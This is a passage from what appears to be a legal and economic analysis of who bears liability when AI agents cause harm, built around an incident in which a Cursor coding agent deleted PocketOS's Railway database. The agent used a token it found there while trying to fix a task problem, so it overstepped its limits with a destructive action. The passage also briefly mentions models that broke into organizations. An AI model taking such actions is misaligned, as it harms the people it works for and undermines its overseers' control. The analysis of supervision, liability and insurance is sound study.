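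PocketOS was careless too, at least in leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it and keeping no recent copy of its data outside Railway. It had used one of the most capable models on the market and written safety rules for the project, but it still needed a backup. Its carelessness would reduce the damages it could recover, and could also make it a defendant if the rental firms sued. In places such as California, where it could not blame the agent, PocketOS might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, but Crane has written that Cursor's and Railway's failures made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable".

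### Lost data and defective products

Even if PocketOS proved negligence, it might recover nothing because, like Hugging Face, it would face the rule against tort damages for purely financial losses. When two companies have a contract, the rule stops either from using tort law to escape the terms it agreed to. It also prevents a single accident from leading to unlimited claims by people who have no contract with the defendant.

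PocketOS could try to avoid the rule by arguing that its data was property and that the deletion destroyed it. Courts have not settled whether data counts as property. The argument is stronger for permanently lost data than for data that Railway restored two days later, because the remaining harm is then mostly lost time.

The rental firms lost business, and as far as anyone knows, they had no contract with Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic. In 1979 California's Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor over customers it lost because of his slow work on the building, even though the county had hired him. In 2019 the same court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied their neighborhood. The rental firms are more like the restaurant in their relationship with PocketOS, whose database existed to serve them, but more like the neighborhood businesses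 in their relationship with Anthropic.

Under strict product liability, PocketOS would not have to prove carelessness, but a similar exclusion applies to financial losses. PocketOS would also have to persuade a court that Cursor is a product rather than a service, and Railway's hosting looks even more like a service.

If PocketOS could overcome those obstacles, it would have a good argument about design. As Crane wrote, instructions to a model are only advice, so the real barrier has to be in the software that carries out the command. Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the command, which suggests the safer design was not expensive. California's courts admit evidence of such later changes in strict liability cases, though not in negligence cases. Even without that evidence, PocketOS could point to the delay Railway's dashboard already had.

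### What the contracts leave

The companies' terms of service might settle most of this before a court reached tort law. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* all put much of the risk on the customer.

| Company | The customer's responsibility | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | Bears every risk of code that Cursor runs automatically, including data loss | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
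| Railway | Must make its own backups, and answers for all use of its access | Twelve months' fees, and nothing for lost data |
| Anthropic | Decides where human review is appropriate | Twelve months' fees, and nothing for lost data |

Anysphere's clause on automatic execution applies only to users who turn that feature on, and Crane did not say whether PocketOS had. That may not matter much, because Cursor's terms have made users bear all the risks of its suggestions since June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). ConductAtlas describes the January 2026 version as making users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on the code.

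PocketOS may not have been on Railway's enterprise agreement, but Railway's *Terms of Service* for ordinary customers also cap damages and require arbitration. The enterprise agreement makes a customer liable for the acts of the "agents" it authorizes, by which the drafters presumably meant people, not software. But it also makes the customer liable for "all uses" of the service that result from its access. That would cover software using the customer's token, so a court applying the "all uses" clause would not need to decide whose act the deletion was.

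The limits in Railway's enterprise agreement do not apply to gross negligence, which in California means a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from ordinary care. To show gross negligence, PocketOS would rely on the warning of April 13. One complaint about a documented feature, made eleven days before the deletion, is probably not enough, though ten complaints might be.

Anthropic's terms may not bind PocketOS, because it used Claude through Cursor and Anthropic's customer was probably Cursor's maker, Anysphere. In that case Anthropic's liability cap would not apply to PocketOS, but PocketOS would also have no contract with Anthropic to sue on. It would have only a tort claim, which the rule on financial losses might defeat.

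The caps can be far smaller than the damage. Suppose PocketOS paid Anysphere $200 a month and Railway $500. If it lost $1,000,000 and both caps held, it could recover at most $1,200 from Anysphere and $6,000 from Railway. A company with terms like these has little need to argue to its customer that the AI acted on its own. It might need that argument against outsiders, such as the rental firms, who never agreed to its cap. But if the firms sued Railway over PocketOS's carelessness, the enterprise agreement would let Railway charge the cost to PocketOS.

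### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose instead that the data had been permanently lost, PocketOS had lost $1,000,000, and neither the caps nor the rule on financial losses applied. If a jury put 40% of the fault on PocketOS, 35% on Anysphere and 25% on Railway, and each defendant paid only its own share, PocketOS would receive $350,000 from Anysphere and $250,000 from Railway, for a total of $600,000.

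If the law also let the jury blame the AI, the jury might assign it half the fault and halve the other shares, leaving 20% for PocketOS, 17.5% for Anysphere and 12.5% for Railway. PocketOS would then receive $175,000 from Anysphere and $125,000 from Railway, a total of $300,000. It could not collect the AI's $500,000 share because software has no money. PocketOS would therefore recover half as much as before, even though its own share of the blame had also halved.

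Under joint liability, PocketOS can collect everything except its own share from either defendant, which must then try to recover part of the money from the other. With the fault divided among the three companies, the total is still $600,000, but if Anysphere is bankrupt, PocketOS can get all of it from Railway instead of only Railway's $250,000 share.

If the AI bore half the fault, joint liability would make PocketOS better off. PocketOS's own share would be 20%, so it could collect $800,000, and Anysphere and Railway would cover the AI's share. Blaming the AI therefore helps the defendants only where each pays its own share, unless the court treats the AI's half as the fault of its user. In that case, PocketOS would be 70% at fault and would recover $300,000 under either system.

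California applies joint liability to financial losses. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless it is more than 50% responsible, and a plaintiff who is more than 50% responsible gets nothing. PocketOS might have to sue in both states, because Anysphere's terms send disputes to courts in Texas and Railway's enterprise agreement sends them to San Francisco. In each court, the defendant could blame the absent company, as section 1714.46(c) expressly allows in California. Each jury might then decide that the absent company was mainly at fault.

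### Agents that hire other agents

Scholars have suggested rules for attributing an agent's acts that would not require a court to sort through each step in this way. These rules are harder to apply when an agent delegates. Suppose Cursor's agent had hired a storage agent run by another company, paid it with PocketOS's card and given it the token, and the storage agent had deleted the volume.

One idea is to treat an AI agent like an employee. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a principal is vicariously liable for what its agent does within the scope of employment, but not normally for what a contractor does. On the real facts, this rule would probably make PocketOS liable to the rental firms. Employees who break a rule while trying to do their job are usually still acting within the scope of employment, and the AI agent deleted the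 database in a bungled attempt to fix a problem in its assigned task.

The limit for acts outside the job is harder to apply to software. If an employee used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency, a court would ask whether the employee meant to serve the employer. An agent that did the same would have no private life, so a court could not treat the mining as personal business. The court could instead ask whether the act grew out of the task, but almost everything an agent does grows out of its task somehow. It is also not obvious that PocketOS is the employer, since Anysphere controls how the agent works. Courts have the same difficulty with temp agency workers and tend to look at who had the right to control the work.

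The employee rule works poorly when one agent hires another. The storage agent looks like a contractor, so PocketOS would not be vicariously liable for it. A human agent who appoints a helper is generally responsible to the principal for what the helper does, but PocketOS could not sue Cursor's agent. PocketOS could then lower its liability by letting its agent outsource the riskiest steps. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* avoids the problem by assuming that the principal has enough control to be liable, but that control is in doubt once its agent has hired another agent the principal doesn't know.

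In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs lack intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards, and so hold the people and companies behind them to duties of reasonable care. The law could also presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its acts. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

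This makes the agent's confession irrelevant. A careful engineer would have checked what was on the volume before deleting it, so the deletion was substandard, whatever produced it. The approach is less helpful in deciding which of PocketOS, Anysphere and Anthropic should be held responsible, since all three helped put the agent into use.

It also works for the storage agent if one step was plainly bad. Suppose Cursor's agent told the storage agent that the volume was an unused test copy. Deleting it would be reasonable given that information, and the fault would lie in the false description. But if the task passed through five agents, each might shorten the description a little, until "a volume that may be shared with the live system" became "an old volume". Each summary could be reasonable on its own. A court would have to judge the chain as a whole, as it might judge a badly organized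 hospital where every nurse had followed instructions, and then decide who was responsible for organizing the chain.

The principal-agent analysis in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) comes closer to answering that. Agency law also makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic trained the model, Anysphere designed the tool, and PocketOS decided what the agent could access and whether anyone supervised it. The rule would not cover Railway, which did not control the agent and whose liability would depend on ordinary negligence law.

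Kolt would also hold an agent built for a particular field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Cursor is built for coding, so Anysphere would face the higher standard for a bug in a program the agent wrote. Anysphere could argue that managing a company's cloud storage is a different job, but its agent was able to do that job and nothing in Cursor stopped it.

Nobody at PocketOS would have selected the storage agent, but under Kolt's approach PocketOS could still be negligent for letting its own agent hire others without restriction and give them credentials. Anysphere could be negligent for building a tool that could do this by default. Either company could have limited hiring to an approved list. This approach is better than the employee rule because outsourcing a dangerous step would not reduce anyone's duty to control it. But if both companies had set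 sensible limits and an approved storage agent had still deleted the data, neither would be liable under this rule. The rental firms would have to find the storage agent's operator and prove that it had been careless.

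## What the rules reward: effects on human oversight

Liability rules determine who pays for an accident like the one at PocketOS, and they also influence how companies act beforehand. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise the agent. Economists can work out how strong that reason is under each rule. Whether real companies respond as predicted is much less certain, because no published study appears to have measured how liability changes the supervision of AI agents.

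### When supervision pays

American courts often decide whether someone was careful enough by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The best-known statement of the test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank because nobody was on board to report a leak. Judge Learned Hand thought the owner should have kept an attendant on the barge during working hours. In the test's modern form, a precaution is required if it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution reduces the chance of that harm.

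*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses a mathematical model to compare how the main liability rules affect people's behavior. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Suppose a business can pay someone $3,000 a year to supervise its agent, and this cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 accident from 5% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $5,000 to $1,000. Supervision is worthwhile for society because it saves $4,000 and costs $3,000. But the business considers only the costs it will bear, which depend on the law.

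| Legal position | Yearly cost with supervision | Yearly cost without | Does the business supervise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts accept the autonomy claim | $3,000 | $0 | No |
| Courts bar the claim, but victims must prove carelessness | $3,000 | $5,000 | Yes, if courts can tell |
| Strict liability | $4,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but the business has only $50,000 | $3,500 | $2,500 | No |
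| Only whoever controls the agent is liable, and supervising it counts as control | $4,000 | $0 | No |

If courts accept the claim that an AI agent acted on its own, the business pays no damages whether or not it supervises the agent, so any money it spends on supervision is wasted.

A bar on the claim, like California's, changes the result only if judges regard supervision as part of reasonable care and can find out whether anyone was supervising. If victims could prove the lack of supervision only half the time, going without it would cost the business an expected $2,500, which is less than the supervisor's pay. Supervision would save the business money only if victims could prove its absence more than 60% of the time.

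The causation rules in negligence law can also fail to reward a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a cheaper kind of supervision costs $1,000 and cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. It saves $2,000, so a careful business would use it. But three in five of the accidents at a business without supervision would have happened anyway. A victim who had only these statistics would lose, because she could not show that supervision would probably have prevented her accident.

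Strict liability avoids these problems because, as Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) points out, courts need to observe only the harm and not the care. However, it works only against a business that can pay. A business with $50,000 can lose only that much, so it has no more reason to prevent a $100,000 accident than a $50,000 one. For a business that cannot pay in full, strict liability can even work worse than negligence, because supervision only makes liability less likely instead of removing it altogether. A business with $70,000 would supervise under a negligence rule, where supervising would cost $3,000 and not supervising $3,500. It would not supervise under strict liability, where supervising would cost $3,700 and not supervising would still cost $3,500.

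Victims also have to find out who harmed them. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed that Anthropic's models had broken in. If only half of all victims traced their losses to the agent, a strictly liable business would expect to pay $2,500 without supervision and $3,500 with it. Shavell proposes raising damages in proportion, so that a business that escapes liability half the time pays double when a victim identifies it. Higher damages would not help against a business with too few assets to pay them.

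Shavell (1980) also distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so she ignores them when deciding how far to drive. A business may ignore the remaining harm in the same way when deciding whether to run an AI agent. If the agent is worth $3,500 a year and supervision costs $3,000, the business will run it with supervision and gain $500, while other people bear an expected $1,000 in harm. Under strict liability, the business would have to pay for that harm too, so it would lose $500 and switch the agent off.

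### Reviewers who approve everything

The example assumes that supervision works. A business might instead pay an employee $300 a year to click "approve" on whatever the agent proposes, which might cut the risk only from 5% to 4.8%. If a court accepted this as reasonable care, the business would have no reason to spend $3,000 on someone who checked the proposals. Under strict liability, the business would lose money on the $300 reviewer, who would reduce its expected damages by only $200, to $4,800.

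Negligence law encourages token reviewers if judges ask only whether a human was involved. A better question is whether the human could have caught the mistake. A clerk who approves 400 refunds in a seven-hour shift has about a minute for each. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a complaint that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

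*Do as AI Say*, a study cited in the oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), tested physicians who read chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. They made more mistakes when the advice was wrong, whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The experiment shows that trained people follow bad advice, but it did not test whether the threat of a lawsuit would have made them check more carefully.

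*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes a further difficulty, using a formal model with no data on actual reviewers. A reviewer's skill does not show in the output, and it decays fastest when the AI is good, because the reviewer rarely has to correct anything. A buyer therefore cannot easily tell good oversight from bad. In the model, a provider can prove its oversight is good only by promising to pay heavily if something goes wrong, since a provider with careless reviewers could not afford that promise. But English courts refuse to enforce a promised payment that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, so the promise may be worth little.

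A reviewer who had little chance of preventing an accident may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person prosecuted over Uber's fatal test drive, fits the description less well, because she could have watched the road.

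Blaming the operator is unfair and creates a poor incentive, because the operator usually cannot redesign the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. It objects that a supervisor who approves an agent's last step risks liability, while the designer of the faulty memory that misled the agent does not. It adds that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately. That seems true for office agents, though the British Parliament has done something close to this for self-driving cars.

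### Europe's duty to oversee

A legislature can also require supervision directly, as the EU's AI Act does for "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, like Workday's, but probably not the catering wholesaler's cost-cutting agent.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority",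 and to support them.

These requirements are sensible and would rule out cases like the clerk with 400 refunds. Article 14 is weaker on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The system's provider only has to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. A recruiter may know that she trusts the software's ranking too much and still read only the first 20 applications.

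The duties are also not yet in force. The main ones were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could therefore keep its exemption by leaving an old design alone, even if a new one would be easier to supervise. The regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support employees' learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees understand it well enough.

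McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human needs a real job, and that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". The worked example supports this, but the business pays for the oversight while the savings go to society as a whole. The business will therefore supervise voluntarily only if it receives enough of the savings.

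Regulation helps most where liability is weak. The business with only $50,000 saves $1,000 a year by not supervising. If it also faced a one-in-ten chance of a $15,000 fine, the expected fine of $1,500 would exceed that saving, and the regulator could impose the fine before anyone was hurt. But a regulator may not know which agents are dangerous or how much supervision each one needs. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators know too little about risk, and injurers sometimes escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

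### The advantage of not looking

In the last row of the table, supervising makes the business responsible, so it is better off not supervising. Some existing law could create the same incentive. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit left open whether a developer that closely controls its agent might be the one who enters a website. A cautious developer could respond by controlling its agent less, though there is no public evidence that any developer has done so.

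Lawmakers can avoid the problem by tying liability to the power to supervise, whether or not anyone uses it. The EU's product liability directive does this by treating a manufacturer as in control for as long as it *can* supply updates. Kolt's proposal has a similar effect because it treats a company's failure to supervise as careless in itself. The business in the example would then gain nothing by choosing not to supervise.

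Firms face a similar temptation not to record risks. Suppose the wholesaler had written a risk assessment in March, noting that its agent might use passwords it found in old emails. If the firm then blocked the agent's access to those emails, the assessment would help it show in a negligence suit that it had taken care. If the firm did nothing, the assessment would help a prosecutor who had to prove that it knew of the risk and ignored it. A firm that had never thought about the risk would have a weaker defense in the negligence suit but a stronger one in the criminal case.

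Similarly, a careful business wants logs because they can prove that someone was watching. If the chance that a victim can prove a lack of supervision is 40% without logs and 80% with them, a careless business expects to pay $2,000 a year without logs and $4,000 with them. The FTC's chairman has praised audit trails, but the companies that supervise their systems least have the least reason to keep them.

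The usual solution is to make missing records count against the company. English negligence law and the EU's product liability directive both do this to some extent. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to IAPP, but an injured person has three years to sue under the directive. A company that deletes its logs in the seventh month may therefore have complied with the AI Act and still have no logs to show the court.

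IAPP also warns deployers that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they must step in, and what happened when the system misbehaved. A court would want the same information to tell a real supervisor from a token one.

### What insurers exclude and what they watch

Insurance changes these incentives because the insurer pays for the accident. In Shavell's model, this does no harm if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. It would charge the business in the example $1,000 a year with supervision and $5,000 without, so supervising would still be cheaper. If the insurer cannot tell, it must charge everyone the same, and supervising no longer saves the customer anything. Insurers then tend to offer only partial cover, so that an accident still costs the customer something.

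Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI and so often covered it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

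Insurers have moved quickly to make the exclusions available. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that state-level records of such exclusions rose from none in mid-2025 to 4,078 by July 31, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, and covers filings with regulators, not policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal (2026), expects rapid adoption but says nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until customers renew their policies.

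The exclusions may lead insurers to claim that an AI acted on its own and policyholders to deny it. If the wholesaler's policy excludes injuries "arising out of" generative AI, the insurer will say that the AI caused the delivery driver's fall on the unlit loading dock. The wholesaler would like to say the same to the driver's lawyers, but it will have to tell its insurer that the real cause was a manager who left the agent unsupervised all weekend. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so the insurer would have the better argument.

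Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But most of these policies require a security event, such as a break-in. If an agent makes an expensive decision using access that its owner deliberately gave it, some insurers may say that no such event took place. The law firm Browne Jacobson, commenting on the OpenAI break-in in *When AI goes off-script*, also finds it unclear whether an agent's autonomous act would trigger cover.

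An insurance exclusion could make a large company supervise its agents more closely, because the company would have to pay for accidents itself. It would probably have little effect on how a small company supervises its agents. A business with $50,000 would respond as in the table, and its victims would also be unable to collect from an insurer. These are predictions, because the exclusions are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

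Some newer insurers are trying to observe directly how much care their customers take. Fortune (2025) reported on AIUC, a startup that combines insurance for AI agents with audits and certification. The voice company ElevenLabs took out the first policy based on AIUC's standard in February 2026, according to AgentInsured, a website about the market. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million and plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing prices on records of what an agent has done.

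These products would give businesses a reason to keep logs, since a good record would lower the premium. They could also lead businesses to replace the $3,000 supervisor with cheaper software. It is too early to know whether insured agents cause less harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, still describes insurers' exposure to agents as "largely unpriced".

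The businesses that most need such insurance may also not want it. Full cover would cost the business with $50,000 at least $4,000 a year, including the supervisor, while going uninsured and unsupervised costs it $2,500. It would buy insurance only if the law required it to, as it does for drivers, and insurers would then have to be willing to sell it.

### The case against strict rules

Companies use agents largely to avoid having people watch, so supervision also removes much of the benefit, which the worked example leaves out. In an article published by TPI Media Group, Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla says that the intent of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues for letting agents earn and spend money by themselves, and warns that owners who bear full liability will "maintain tight control"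 and limit what their agents can do. It proposes holding owners liable at first, then moving gradually to compulsory insurance and to agents that put up cryptocurrency as security for the damage they cause.

But a strictly liable business would supervise only if that cost less than the accidents it would prevent. If the supervisor cost $6,000 instead of $3,000, the business would do without one and pay for the occasional accident, which is also the cheapest result for society. Negligence is more likely to produce too much supervision, because businesses that fear a court will wrongly find them careless may take excessive precautions.

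The objection is stronger where an agent mostly benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose a housing charity uses an agent to answer tenants' calls about broken heating at night. The agent saves the charity $2,000 a year and is worth another $5,000 to the tenants. Under strict liability the charity would have to spend $4,000 on supervision and expected damages, so it would probably stop using the agent, although the agent does more good than harm. A negligence rule would not change this if the courts required the $3,000 supervisor.

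Strict rules can also burden people who can do little about the risk. The owner of the four-person pest control firm can check messages before they go out, but he cannot inspect or retrain the model. If the developer could prevent the same mistakes for $30 per customer, making each customer spend $3,000 would be wasteful. Small firms may also struggle to insure themselves. Rosanes reports that contractors who lose cover for generative AI cannot replace it with a policy from a state-licensed insurer. However, InsureYourAgent, a website that compares such policies, lists one for small and medium businesses that HSB launched in March 2026.

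Customers can choose safer agents only if they know how risky each one is. Shavell's 1980 paper illustrates this with restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, careless restaurants lose business, and the liability rule does not matter. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, so none does. The pest control owner is in much the same position as diners who know only the average risk, because he may have read that agents make mistakes but cannot tell which agent makes fewer.

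This argument supports making developers liable, not accepting the autonomy claim. A developer's contract can undo that liability by leaving the customer with nearly all the risk, as PocketOS's contracts may. The developer may also argue that the customer set the agent up badly. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts many disputes of this kind. They will be expensive, since by the estimates in Shavell's 2008 article, running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.
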